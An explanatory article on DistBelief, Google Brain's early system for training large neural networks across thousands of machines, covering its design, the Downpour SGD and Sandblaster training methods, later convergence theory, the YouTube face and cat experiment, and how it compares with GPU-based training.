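# DistBelief: Google Brain's first system for training neural networks across thousands of machines

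## What DistBelief was and why Google built it

DistBelief was a software system for training neural networks on large clusters of ordinary computers. The Google Brain team built it. This research group started in 2011 at X (then Google X), the company's laboratory for speculative projects. Jeffrey Dean, Greg Corrado and ten co-authors described DistBelief in 2012 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to Dean's page on Google's research site, hundreds of projects inside Google used the system. Google later replaced it with TensorFlow, a more general system that the company released to the public in 2015.

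### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes them through layers of simple units, or nodes, to produce an answer, such as a score for each kind of object the picture might show. A node multiplies each value it receives by an adjustable number, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and training means finding values for them that produce good answers.

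To do this, a training program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer and measures the error. It then works out, for each parameter, how fast the error changes as that parameter changes. This rate is the gradient, and the standard way of computing it, backpropagation, starts from the output layer and goes back through the network layer by layer. If raising a parameter would raise the error, the program lowers the parameter a little, and the other way round. With w for the parameter, Δw for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which scales the size of the step, the rule is

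w′ = w − η Δw

For example, a parameter of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.48. Computing the gradient from all the training data before every step would take far too long, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small sample of examples, called a mini-batch, and takes many rough steps instead of a few exact ones.

Each step of SGD starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so a second computer can't begin step two while the first is still working on step one. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, the 2012 paper that introduced DistBelief, Dean, Corrado and colleagues called traditional SGD inherently sequential and therefore impractical on very large data sets.

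### From an undergraduate thesis to Google Brain

Dean had tried to get around this problem two decades earlier, as an undergraduate at the University of Minnesota. His thesis, as described in Synced's *Jeff Dean’s 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018), compared two ways of dividing backpropagation among processors. In the "pattern-partitioned" version, now called data parallelism, every processor held the whole network and worked on its own share of the examples. In the pipelined version, a form of model parallelism, each processor held only some of the neurons, and the examples passed from one processor to the next.

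Dean ran both on a 32-processor machine. In Patel's interview, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he says he naively expected 32 processors to be enough for "really awesome neural nets". They were nowhere near enough. Dean's later, rough estimate is that neural networks needed about a million times more computing power than the computers of 1990 offered before they began to work on real problems. (Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, gives the hoped-for number of processors as sixty-four, but the million is the same.) Dean credits Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, with closing the gap from about 2008. But if computing power doubled every eighteen months, it would have doubled fourteen times from 1990 to 2011, an increase of about 16,000 times. Closing the gap would have required another factor of about sixty, and using many processors at once was the obvious way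 to get it.

In early 2011, Dean ran into Andrew Ng in one of Google's office kitchens, according to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016). Ng, a Stanford computer scientist consulting for Google, told him about Project Marvin, a neural-network effort he had recently helped set up with money from X. Dean worked on it during the fifth of working time that Google let employees spend outside their main jobs, and soon suggested bringing in Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience. Quoc Le, one of Ng's graduate students, joined as the first intern in late spring. By then, some of the engineers were already calling the project Google Brain.

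Dean's accounts agree that he met Ng in the kitchen but differ on the date. In *Stanford AI Club* (2025), the transcript of a talk, Dean places the meeting in 2012 and recalls that Ng had just started spending a day a week at Google and had not yet decided what to do there. Ng's students were getting good results on speech, and Dean replied that they should train really big networks. In a Latent Space podcast interview, Dean dates the start of this work to "late 2011". In *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2015), he says the effort began "three years ago", or around the beginning of 2012.

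The earlier date for the meeting is much safer. *Brain*, the X laboratory's page on the project, also places the team at work in 2011 and dates its move from X into Google to late 2012. A first meeting in 2012 would leave very little time before the team's papers of that year. The later dates may mark when Dean went from part-time interest to building a large training system, which is what the 2015 abstract describes.

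Accounts also differ in whom they put at the center. Ng told Fortune (2018) of "Google Brain, which I led", whereas The New York Times in 2016 called Dean its de facto head. They may both be right, since Ng left in the project's second year. X's own Moonshot Podcast has a *Deep Dive* episode with each man. The one with Dean, from August 2025, presents the project as the origin of his work on scaling up neural networks. The one with Ng has a chapter on why he came to X with these ideas and another on Dean as his "partner in crime". It seems that Ng brought the proposal and Dean brought long experience of making thousands of computers work together.

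Dean called the return to the subject of his old thesis "Ironic" in a profile by Yang (2012) that October. He explained in the *Stanford AI Club* talk that the team chose the name DistBelief, which sounds like "disbelief", partly "because people didn't believe it was going to work".

### Why the team wrote a new system

By 2011 many researchers trained their networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images that are also very fast at the arithmetic of neural networks. A GPU has its own memory, typically under 6 gigabytes according to Dean and colleagues. A network of 1.7 billion parameters, at 4 bytes each, needs 6.8 gigabytes for the parameters alone, and training also requires memory for gradients and node values. When a network does not fit, data must keep moving between the GPU and the rest of the computer, which removes most of the speed advantage. Researchers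 often responded by shrinking the data or the network.

The memory limit mattered more for some tasks than others. DistBelief's speech network, with 42 million parameters, takes up only 168 megabytes, and the system's developers accepted that shrinking worked well enough for small problems such as speech. They thought it a poor option for high-resolution images. The limit therefore mattered mostly for networks larger than hardly anyone had yet tried to train. By Dean's account, the largest in the literature then had between 10 and 50 million parameters. Google also chose ordinary processors because its data centers had a great many of them and, as Dean recalled at Stanford, no GPUs or other accelerators at the time.

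Google also had software for spreading work over such processors, some of it written by Dean. MapReduce, which Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat had presented in 2004, splits a large body of data into portions, processes them in parallel and combines the results. This suits a job that needs one pass over the data. Training consists of a very long series of small passes, each of which needs the result of the one before, and Dean and colleagues judged MapReduce ill-suited to it. They also considered GraphLab, a framework for computations on graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. A neural network is a graph in which whole layers of nodes follow the same pattern of connections, and a program designed for that pattern can do the arithmetic in large regular blocks. GraphLab was designed for graphs of any shape and would not have exploited this regularity. Both judgments are plausible,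 but the paper reports no measurements to support them.

Other groups kept each network small enough for one machine. One proposal was to train many small networks on a farm of GPUs and average their predictions. Another was to redesign the network so it would divide more easily. The Google team wanted single networks with a few billion parameters and no restrictions on their form.

### Cutting one network across many machines

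To use DistBelief, a researcher defined what each node in each layer computed and which messages the nodes exchanged during the forward pass (toward the output) and the backward pass (for backpropagation). For a large network, the researcher also divided the nodes among several machines. DistBelief then spread the work on each machine over all its processor cores, carried messages between machines, and made sure that no computation started before its inputs had arrived.

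To process a mini-batch, each machine first computes its own nodes in the lowest layer of the divided neural network. It sends a node's value to another machine only if the node has a connection there, and it sends the value once, however many connections there are. The machines repeat this for each layer up to the top, and then error information passes back down across the same boundaries between machines. Each machine handles only its own piece of the neural network, so memory is no longer the obstacle. Split over 81 machines, the 1.7 billion parameters come to about 21 million each, or 84 megabytes.

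How much time this division saved depended on the network. Dean and colleagues measured speedup as the average time for one mini-batch of plain SGD on a single machine, divided by the time on N machines. The 42-million-parameter speech network ran fastest on 8 machines, at 2.2 times its single-machine speed, or about 28% of the ideal eightfold speedup. Adding more machines made training slower again. The largest image network, with 1.7 billion parameters, ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, or about 15% of the ideal. Efficiency nearly always falls as machines are added, so the lower percentage on about ten times as many machines does not mean that the image network divided less well. It could make use of dozens of machines, far more than the speech network could.

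The main reason is that the speech network is fully connected, which means that every node takes input from every node in the layer below. Its hidden layers (those between input and output) have 2,560 nodes each. If 8 machines share such a layer equally, each computes 320 nodes, which takes 320 × 2,560, or about 819,000, multiplications for every example, and must first receive the other 2,240 values of the layer below. With 16 machines, each does half as many multiplications but must receive 2,400 values. As more machines are added, communication eventually limits the speed.

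In the image networks, a node in a filtering layer takes input only from a patch of 10 by 10 nodes below it. If each machine handles its own region of the picture, only the patches that straddle a border need values from another machine. The team timed three image networks, with 80 million, 330 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the larger ones gained more from extra machines. The speech network was both the smallest of the four and the only fully connected one, so the benchmark doesn't show exactly how much of its poor speedup was due to its size and how much to its full connectivity.

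Even the image networks fell far short of the ideal, mostly because of stragglers, according to the paper. These are machines that are slower than the rest. The machines go through the layers in phases, and a phase ends only when the slowest machine has finished. If each machine had a 1% chance of a hiccup in each phase, hiccups would delay about 8% of phases with 8 machines and about 56% with 81. Even when no machine is faulty, some variation in speed is unavoidable on a large shared cluster, because other people's programs compete for the same processors.

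### Replicas and the parameter server

Splitting one network into more and more pieces was therefore a poor way to use thousands of machines. For its largest networks, the team could efficiently use 32 machines with an average of 16 busy cores each, or 512 cores in total. To use the tens of thousands of cores that Google could supply, DistBelief added data parallelism. It ran many complete copies of the network, called replicas, at the same time, each on a different part of the training data. Each replica could itself be split across several machines.

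The replicas had to share their updates, or they would have become separate networks. They did this through a parameter server, a group of machines that together held the current value of every parameter. Each machine, or shard, stored a portion of the parameters (a tenth, if there were ten shards) and applied the updates to that portion. In the simplest arrangement, a replica fetched the current parameters, computed a gradient on one mini-batch and sent it to the shards, which updated the parameters. No single computer had to hold or transmit the full set, because each machine in a replica exchanged data only with the shards that stored the parameters for its part of the network.

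This design does not specify how often the replicas should send their results or whether they should wait for one another. The team wrote two training methods that differ on these points. In Downpour SGD, every replica sends its gradients without waiting for the others. In Sandblaster L-BFGS, a coordinating program directs the replicas through large batches of data.

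## Training a speech model with Downpour SGD and Sandblaster L-BFGS

Dean and colleagues compared the two methods by training the same speech network with each. Each input to the network covered 11 consecutive, overlapping frames of sound, each 25 milliseconds long, with 40 numbers describing the sound energy in each frame. The network classified the middle frame as one of 8,192 acoustic states, which are roughly fragments of speech sounds. The team trained it on 1.1 billion examples with weak (approximate) labels and tested it on examples not used in training.

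The network has 41.8 million parameters. About 1.1 million connect the 440 input values (11 × 40) to the 2,560 nodes of the first hidden layer. There are four hidden layers of this size, and the three sets of connections between them have 2,560 × 2,560 parameters each, or 19.7 million in total. The output layer adds 2,560 × 8,192, or 21.0 million, which is half of all the parameters. The network fits easily on one GPU, so the team could also compare its cluster with the usual alternative of training on a single GPU.

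### How Downpour SGD works

The appendix to the 2012 paper contains the program that each Downpour SGD replica runs, a loop of four steps:

1. On every n_fetch-th pass through the loop, ask the parameter server for the current parameters.
2. Take the next mini-batch and compute its gradient.
3. Add the gradient to a running total, and also apply it at once to the replica's own copy of the parameters.
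4. On every n_push-th pass, send the total to the parameter server and reset it to zero.

Each shard then updates its own parameters by the usual SGD rule.

The local update in step 3 matters when n_fetch is larger than 1, because the replica then keeps training its own copy between fetches. Setting both intervals to 5 would cut network traffic to a fifth, but each copy would drift further from the shared parameters. The team set both to 1 in its experiments to keep the comparison with ordinary SGD simple, although this produces the most traffic. For every mini-batch, a replica of the speech network receives its 168 megabytes of parameters and sends a gradient of the same size, so 200 replicas transfer about 67 gigabytes each time they all complete one. Fetching, pushing and computing run in separate threads, so a replica can keep computing during the transfers.

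Downpour SGD tolerates machine failures better than synchronous training, where one failure delays the whole process. When a machine fails in Downpour SGD, only its replica stops, and the others keep updating the shared parameters. A restarted replica can fetch the current values and rejoin.

Hogwild, an earlier asynchronous method that Niu, Recht, Ré and Wright published in 2011, was designed for processors that share one computer's memory. The processors write new parameter values without locking the memory, so one can overwrite another's work. If two processors both read 10 and each wants to subtract 1, both may write 9, and one update is lost. This seldom happens when each example affects only a few parameters, but in a fully connected network an example can affect nearly all of them. Downpour SGD sends the amount of the change instead of the new value, and the shard locks the parameter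 while it makes the change, so both subtractions count and the result is 8.

No update gets lost this way, but the replicas still work from inconsistent information. Dean and colleagues listed several reasons:

- While a replica computes a gradient, other replicas change the shared parameters, so the gradient is almost always slightly out of date when it arrives.
- The shards work independently. At a given moment, some may have applied more updates than others, or the same updates in a different order, and a replica that fetches from all of them gets a mixture.
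- Fetching and pushing run in separate threads, which can add subtler mismatches in the age of the parameters.

### What staleness does, and how Adagrad helps

Suppose a network has a single parameter, w, and its error is w²/2. The error is lowest at w = 0, and the gradient is w. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary SGD removes a tenth of w at each step, so if w starts at 10, after 20 steps it is 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2.

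If 20 replicas read w = 10 at the same moment, each computes a gradient of 10 and pushes it to the server. The server subtracts 0.1 × 10 = 1 twenty times, which leaves w at −10. The last gradient to arrive has a staleness of 19. The error is as large as at the start, and if all the replicas read together again, the next round returns w to 10. With 10 replicas, w would have reached exactly zero, while with 30 it would have ended at −20, farther from zero than it started. At a fixed learning rate, adding replicas can therefore make a stable training run unstable.

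This is a worst case, since real replicas don't all read at once, but staleness of this size is normal. *Staleness-aware Async-SGD for Distributed Deep Learning* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that includes Downpour SGD as a special case. With 30 workers and an update after every gradient, average staleness was close to 30, and it almost never exceeded 60. *Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization for Sequence Training of Deep Neural Networks*, by Heigold, McDermott and colleagues at Google, describes using DistBelief for a slower kind of speech training, which scores whole utterances. With 50 replicas, the part of the gradient that came from the speech decoder was on average about a minute old, or a few hundred updates. Yet the highest stable learning rate fell only by half, from 0.002 with a single replica to 0.001. A real network evidently tolerates staleness much better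 than the example suggests.

The Google team's main remedy was Adagrad, a rule that Duchi, Hazan and Singer had published in 2011 for other purposes. It gives every parameter its own learning rate. For parameter i at update K, with Δw for the gradients, the rate is

η(i, K) = γ / √(Δw(i, 1)² + Δw(i, 2)² + … + Δw(i, K)²)

where γ is a constant for the whole network. A parameter that has received many large gradients therefore gets small steps. Each shard can compute the rates by itself, because it needs only the gradients of the parameters it stores.

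With γ = 1 in the example, the first push moves w by 10/√100 = 1, as before. The second moves it by 10/√200, or about 0.71, and the twentieth by 0.22. Together the 20 pushes move w by about 7.6, so it ends near 2.4 instead of −10. A γ of 1 is ten times the fixed rate, which fits the team's advice that γ should generally be larger than the best fixed rate, perhaps by an order of magnitude.

Adagrad makes slower progress when every gradient is fresh. With the same γ, 20 steps bring w only to about 3.8, compared with 1.2 at the fixed rate. The number of replicas is also still limited, since 200 simultaneous pushes would send w to about −17. Dean and colleagues wrote that Adagrad extends the number of replicas that can usefully work together. They combined it with a warm start, in which a single replica trains alone before the others join, presumably because gradients are large and change quickly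 at the beginning. In the speech experiments this phase took about 10 hours. They reported that the two measures together "virtually eliminated stability concerns".

The team conjectured that Adagrad worked so well because it stabilizes volatile parameters and adjusts the learning rate to suit each layer. Simulations by Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning*, support the choice of Adagrad, since it and plain SGD were much more robust to stale gradients than several newer update rules.

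### How Sandblaster L-BFGS works

Sandblaster avoids stale gradients by having all the replicas use the same parameters until they have finished a large batch of data. It then makes a single update. This is only worthwhile if each update improves the model much more than a step of SGD does, and L-BFGS is a way of choosing such updates.

In the one-parameter example, the gradient falls from 10 to 9 when w moves from 10 to 9. Dividing the change in the gradient by the change in w gives the curvature of the error, which is 1. Dividing the current gradient, 9, by this curvature gives a step of 9, which takes w straight to the minimum. With 42 million parameters, a full table of curvatures would have nearly 1.8 quadrillion entries. L-BFGS instead computes a good direction from a short history of recent changes in the parameters and gradients, then searches along it for a suitable step length.

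Even a short L-BFGS history takes up a lot of space, because each item in it is as long as the list of parameters. Sandblaster therefore keeps the whole history on the shards of the parameter server. A separate program, the coordinator, runs the algorithm without holding the parameters. It sends the shards simple commands, such as to add two lists or multiply a list by a number, and each shard stores its own results. The paper's example has 1 billion parameters on 10 shards. To compute the inner product of two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, each shard processes its own 100 million entries and sends a single number, so only ten numbers have to be sent in total.

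The coordinator also has to keep slow replicas from holding up the batch. It divides the batch into portions much smaller than one replica's equal share, and gives each replica a new portion whenever it is free. Suppose there are 1,000 portions and 10 replicas, one of them half as fast as the rest. Giving each replica 100 portions would make the batch take twice as long as it would with 10 fast replicas, while handing out portions as replicas become free makes it take only about 5% longer. Near the end, the coordinator gives the unfinished portions to several replicas and uses whichever result arrives first, a technique Google already used in MapReduce.

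Sandblaster L-BFGS requires much less communication than Downpour SGD. Each replica fetches parameters once per batch and sends its accumulated gradient after every few portions, so a crash loses little work.

### The speech results

Ordinary SGD with a single replica, split over 8 machines, was the slowest method. Downpour SGD with 20 replicas was significantly faster, and adding Adagrad made it modestly faster still. Sandblaster L-BFGS with 2,000 replicas was considerably faster than either, but Downpour SGD with Adagrad and only 200 replicas was the fastest.

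To compare resource use as well as speed, the team measured how long each method took to reach 16% accuracy on the test set with different numbers of machines. (Random guessing among the 8,192 possible answers would give about 0.012%.) For any given number of machines or processor cores, Downpour SGD with Adagrad reached 16% first. With a fixed learning rate, Downpour often failed to reach it in the time allowed. Dean and colleagues concluded that Downpour with Adagrad was clearly the best choice for up to 2,000 cores. They thought Sandblaster might win with an extremely large number of cores, such as 30,000, because it uses network bandwidth more efficiently and was still gaining from additional cores. This was an extrapolation, as their chart stops at about 12,000 cores.

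They also claimed that the cluster reached the same accuracy as a GPU in less than a tenth of the time. The 16% comparison can't be the basis for this claim, because it plots the GPU's time on the same axis as the cluster's, and that axis runs from 10 to 80 hours, so the largest possible ratio is eight. The claim may refer to another level of accuracy, or to training time without the 10-hour warm start.

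Even if the figure is right, it compares one GPU with a large part of a data center. If each of the 200 replicas ran on just one machine, a cluster ten times as fast as the GPU would take 20 machine-hours to do one GPU-hour of work. With 8 machines per replica, as in the single-replica test, it would take 160. The team also plotted results by number of cores, counting the GPU's own cores, but these are simple arithmetic units and not equivalent to the cores of an ordinary processor. The team's stated aim was the best accuracy in the shortest time, "regardless of resource requirements". That was sensible for a company with thousands of processors available and no GPUs in its data centers, but faster training doesn't make the cluster more efficient than the GPU.

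A fairer test would have used several GPUs, though they might not have closed the gap. Microsoft's *On Parallelizability of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Speech DNNs* examined a speech network of 46 million parameters, almost the same size as Google's. Splitting the network worked best on only 3 GPUs, and data parallelism with mini-batches of 1,024 examples brought no benefit even on 2. With larger mini-batches and compressed data, the estimated speedup rose to five times or more.

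Accuracy on single frames is also an imperfect measure of a speech recognizer. When Heigold and colleagues later trained a network on whole utterances, it made fewer word errors but more frame errors.

### What theory has since established

Dean and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that there was little theory to explain why Downpour SGD should work. Most existing proofs were for convex problems, in which the error is bowl-shaped and any point with zero gradient is a lowest point. The error of a neural network has many valleys, and finding the deepest is generally intractable. Proofs for such problems therefore guarantee only that the method will reach a point where the gradient is close to zero, which need not be a good solution. They also require a suitable learning rate, since asynchronous SGD fails even on the convex function w²/2 when the steps are too large.

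In *Asynchronous Parallel Stochastic Gradient for Nonconvex Optimization*, Lian, Huang and colleagues (2015) gave the first such proof and named DistBelief as one of the systems they wanted to explain. They showed that after K updates the average squared gradient is at most a constant divided by √K, the same rate as for ordinary SGD. A mini-batch gradient is already a rough estimate, so staleness hardly matters if it adds little to the error. This requires K to be at least proportional to the square of the maximum staleness. The number of workers that can help efficiently therefore grows with √K, so a run of a million updates can use ten times as many as a run of 10,000.

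The proof for clusters does not match DistBelief exactly. It treats the parameter server as one machine that applies each update in an indivisible step, which DistBelief's independent shards did not guarantee. Lian and colleagues proved a similar result for mixed reads, but for processors sharing one memory. Both proofs are for SGD without Adagrad.

Other researchers adjusted the learning rate for the delay. Zhang and colleagues divided it by the staleness of each gradient and proved convergence at the usual rate. In the example with 20 replicas, their rule would leave w at about 5.5, which is slow but safe. *AdaDelay* (2015) gives another delay-dependent rule and proves results for convex problems.

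A convergence guarantee that depends on the maximum staleness can be far too pessimistic. Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays*, imagined one machine that needs a microsecond per gradient and another that needs a second. The slow machine's gradients are a million updates old, but they make up only one in a million of the total. Zhang, Liu and Zhu (2018), in *Taming Convergence for Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent with Unbounded Delay*, had already proved convergence with no upper limit on the delay. The guarantee in Koloskova (2022), *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, depends on the average delay instead of the maximum, and the one in Mishchenko and colleagues depends on the number of workers. Both use learning rates that shrink for older gradients.

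More recent work asks how many seconds training takes, not how many updates. Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringmaster ASGD*, started from a limit that two of them had proved in 2023. With n workers and all data from the same source, the shortest time that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

T = min over m ≤ n of H(m) × (LΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/(mε²))

Here H(m) is the harmonic mean of the times that the m fastest workers need for one gradient. L measures how quickly the gradient can change, Δ is the gap between the starting error and the lowest possible one, σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradients, and ε is the target for the squared gradient. The best earlier guarantees for asynchronous SGD had the same form but always used all n workers. If one worker needs 1 second per gradient and 99 others need 100 seconds each, H is 1 second for the fast worker alone and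 about 50 seconds for the whole group, so the guarantee for the whole group is about 50 times worse when the gradients have little noise.

Ringmaster ASGD reaches the limit by making a small change to the usual method so that the server discards any gradient whose staleness has reached a set threshold. The server doesn't need to know in advance which workers are slow. *Optimal Asynchronous Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends the threshold approach to gradients with occasional extreme errors, which the earlier assumptions excluded.

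Asynchronous training is harder when workers hold different kinds of data, because no other worker can make up for one that stops. Maranjyan (2025), in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*, found an asynchronous method that reaches the best possible time in this case too, but that time is longer than when all workers hold the same kind of data. Tyurin (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Asynchronous Optimization Is Surprisingly Difficult*, proved that even when the data differ only slightly, slow workers hold back any method once the required precision is high enough. Downpour SGD gave each replica its own subset of the data, but the 2012 paper does not specify how the team divided it. If they did so at random, the subsets were close to interchangeable, and a slow replica held little that the others lacked.

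## The billion-parameter image network and the Google products that followed

The speech network fit on a single GPU, so training it could only show that DistBelief saved time. The team then used images to test what a network too large for one machine could do. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels showing which images contained them. Le was the team's former intern, and his co-authors included Dean, Corrado and Ng.

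### Training on ten million video frames

The team trained the network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using unlabeled color images of 200 by 200 pixels. Because there were no labels to compare the output with, they used an autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its own input. It had three stages of three layers each. In the first stage, each node in the filtering layer took input from a patch of 18 by 18 pixels. A pooling node then combined neighboring filter outputs by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which made its value less sensitive to small shifts in the picture. The third layer evened out local differences in brightness and contrast.

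For each training image, every stage tries to minimize

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

Here x is the stage's input, W₁ contains the parameters that turn x into filter outputs, and W₂ contains the parameters that turn those outputs back into a copy of x. The first term is the error in that copy. The second term, weighted by λ = 0.1, penalizes activity in the pooling nodes. Hⱼ contains the fixed weights from the filters to pooling node j, and ε is a constant.

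Suppose two filters give outputs of 3 and 4 for the same picture. With weights of 1 and ignoring λ and ε, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 if the filters feed the same pooling node and 3 + 4 = 7 if they feed different ones. Training therefore tends to group filters that respond to the same pictures, so a pooling node can come to respond to several variants of one thing.

The network had about 1 billion parameters, so each replica was split across 169 machines with 16 cores apiece. The team ran five replicas, using 845 of the cluster's 1,000 machines, and divided the parameter server into 256 shards. Training took three days on 16,000 cores. With so few replicas, a typical gradient would have been only about four updates old, so staleness was a much smaller problem than in the speech experiments with 200 replicas.

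### How the team found the face and cat nodes

Le and colleagues searched the trained network for the node that best detected faces, using 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random other objects. For each node, they recorded the highest and lowest output over these images, tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between, and kept the threshold that best separated faces from the other images. The best node classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time.

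This procedure uses labels to choose the node and the threshold, and it chooses them using the same images on which it measures accuracy. Luck in searching so many nodes explains little of the result, because the best node in the same network before training reached only 67.0%. The best of 100,000 simple filters, each a patch cut from a training image, reached 74%. When the team removed every training image in which a standard face detector found a face and trained the network again, the best node's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The network evidently needed faces in its training images to develop a good face node, but those faces didn't need to be labeled.

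The team also searched for the image that would most strongly activate the best node, by holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the pixels. The result looked like a face. The same method produced a cat's face for another node, and this node made the project famous. It was the least accurate of the three detectors the team reported, scoring 74.8% on cats (74.6% in one of the paper's tables), compared with 76.7% for the best node on human bodies. Guessing would again have scored 64.8%.

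### The ImageNet result and the two abstracts

A more useful test of these features was classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that people have sorted into categories. The team took a network that had learned from unlabeled YouTube and ImageNet pictures, added a classifier for each category, and trained the whole network on labeled images. On the 2011 release, which had about 14 million images and 22,000 categories, the network named the right category 15.8% of the time. The previous best was 9.3%, and random guessing would score less than 0.005%.

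The same network reached 13.6% when it started from random parameters and saw only labeled images, so the unlabeled images account for only 2.2 of the 6.5 percentage points of this gain. On an older release with about 10,000 categories, the network beat the previous best of 16.7% only with unlabeled training, scoring 19.2% with it and 16.1% without it.

Dean and colleagues reported using DistBelief's Downpour SGD to train a network of 1.7 billion parameters on 16 million ImageNet images in 21,000 categories. It achieved an accuracy of over 15%, a relative improvement of over 60% on the best earlier result they knew of. They referred readers to Le's paper for details, but that paper describes a somewhat different network, with 1 billion parameters and images of 200 by 200 pixels instead of 100 by 100. The two papers may report the same experiment or two closely related ones, so they shouldn't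 count as independent confirmations.

The abstract of the DistBelief paper exists in two versions. In the full paper and on Google's page for it, the network is "30x larger than previously reported in the literature", but in the abstract on the conference's page, it is 100 times larger. Neither version names the earlier network. For a network of 1.7 billion parameters, a factor of 30 implies a predecessor with about 57 million, and a factor of 100 implies one with about 17 million. Le and colleagues put other large networks at around 10 million parameters, which would fit the factor of 100 better. The factor of 30 fits a network of 60 million parameters that a group in Toronto presented at the same conference.

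Both factors also exaggerate the difference in computation. The Toronto network was convolutional, so it applied the same filter parameters at many positions in the picture. Its first layer used 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 parameters, about 35,000 in total, to compute the values of some 253,000 nodes. With separate parameters for each node, as in Google's autoencoder, this layer alone would have needed 92 million, more than the entire network contained.

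### The challenge from GPUs

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the Toronto group, trained the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) on two GPUs in five to six days. They used the training set for ImageNet's annual contest, which had 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Their entry won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An answer counted as wrong only if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks; a single one had an error rate of 18.2%.

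The tasks differed too much for a meaningful comparison between two GPUs running for six days and 16,000 cores running for three. Those cores were also not all busy. In the DistBelief benchmark, 81 machines trained the largest image network only about 12 times as fast as one machine did, and each of Le's replicas used twice as many machines as that.

The only images on which both groups reported results were those in the 2009 release of ImageNet, which had about 10,000 categories. Le and colleagues' network classified 19.2% of its test images correctly. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a far smaller network, with one more layer than their contest network, and it classified 32.6% correctly, 1.7 times the accuracy. Each group made its own split of the images into halves for training and testing, but both reported that the choice of split made little difference.

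Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed their success to several features of the design. Their nodes output zero for negative inputs and passed positive inputs on unchanged, which made training several times faster than with the usual S-shaped response. They enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, and they switched off a random half of the nodes in two layers at each training step, a technique called dropout. Without these two measures, the network overfitted, fitting the training images too closely and doing worse on new ones. A network with 60 million parameters was already large enough to overfit a dataset of this size, so a cluster that could hold a billion would not have helped.

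*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) showed that training a neural network with a billion parameters did not require a cluster like Google's. The group, from Stanford and the chipmaker Nvidia, included Ng. They built a cluster of 16 servers with four GPUs each and linked them with InfiniBand, a type of connection much faster than ordinary Ethernet. Three of these servers could train a neural network with 1 billion parameters in a couple of days, and all 16 could train one with 11.2 billion in about three days.

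Coates and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 10 million YouTube thumbnails and a network of 1.8 billion parameters. Unlike Google, they trained the stages one at a time and used the same parameters for encoding and decoding to save memory. The network's best face node reached 88.2%, higher than in the original experiment, but its best cat node reached only 73.0%. Their 11.2-billion-parameter network did slightly worse on faces, at 86.5%, and also did worse on cats and bodies. They called this surprising and suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

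These experiments show that large networks don't need thousands of ordinary processors, but they support splitting a network across processors. Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each of two GPUs, because the network they wanted did not fit in one GPU's 3 gigabytes of memory, and let the GPUs communicate only at certain layers. The two-GPU network's error rate, counting only the first guess, was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. Coates and colleagues gave each GPU its own region of the picture and fetched values across the borders, much as DistBelief did between machines.

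The Stanford group had all its GPUs work on the same mini-batch instead of using replicas. The group calculated that, for a network of 250 million parameters, a GPU could compute a gradient in milliseconds per image, but sending the gigabyte of results over ordinary Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds. Sharing a mini-batch also meant that no gradient was ever stale. Faster processors made the connections between them more important, so Google's machines, which had slower processors, could use slower connections.

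### Speech recognition on Android

In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, an August post on Google's research blog, Vanhoucke (2012) asked what the point of "a gigantic cat detector" might be and answered that the same combination of data, computing power and learning methods could solve practical problems. Google had begun using a neural network for speech recognition on phones with Jelly Bean, then the latest version of Android. The research behind it cut the error rate by over 20%. If that reduction is relative, as such figures usually are, a system that had misheard 15 words in 100 would now mishear fewer than 12.

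The network replaced Gaussian mixture models, which describe each fragment of speech sound as a blend of bell curves and had been the industry standard for 30 years, according to *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015). For the reduction in word errors, Vanhoucke cited *Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly and Nguyen, 2012), which used 5,870 hours of recordings from Google's Voice Search and 1,400 hours from YouTube. Later Google slides put the reduction at more than 30%, but they cite blog posts from both 2012 and 2015, so this figure probably includes later improvements.

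Vanhoucke credited larger speech databases, GPUs, computing clusters and a better understanding of how to scale up the algorithms, but did not mention DistBelief. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), the white paper on DistBelief's successor, lists speech recognition among the products that used DistBelief and cites Vanhoucke's post. Dean and colleagues had also described their speech network as one for "a commercial speech recognition service". This is good evidence that DistBelief contributed to the product, but it doesn't show how much of the launched model's training ran on DistBelief and how much on GPUs.

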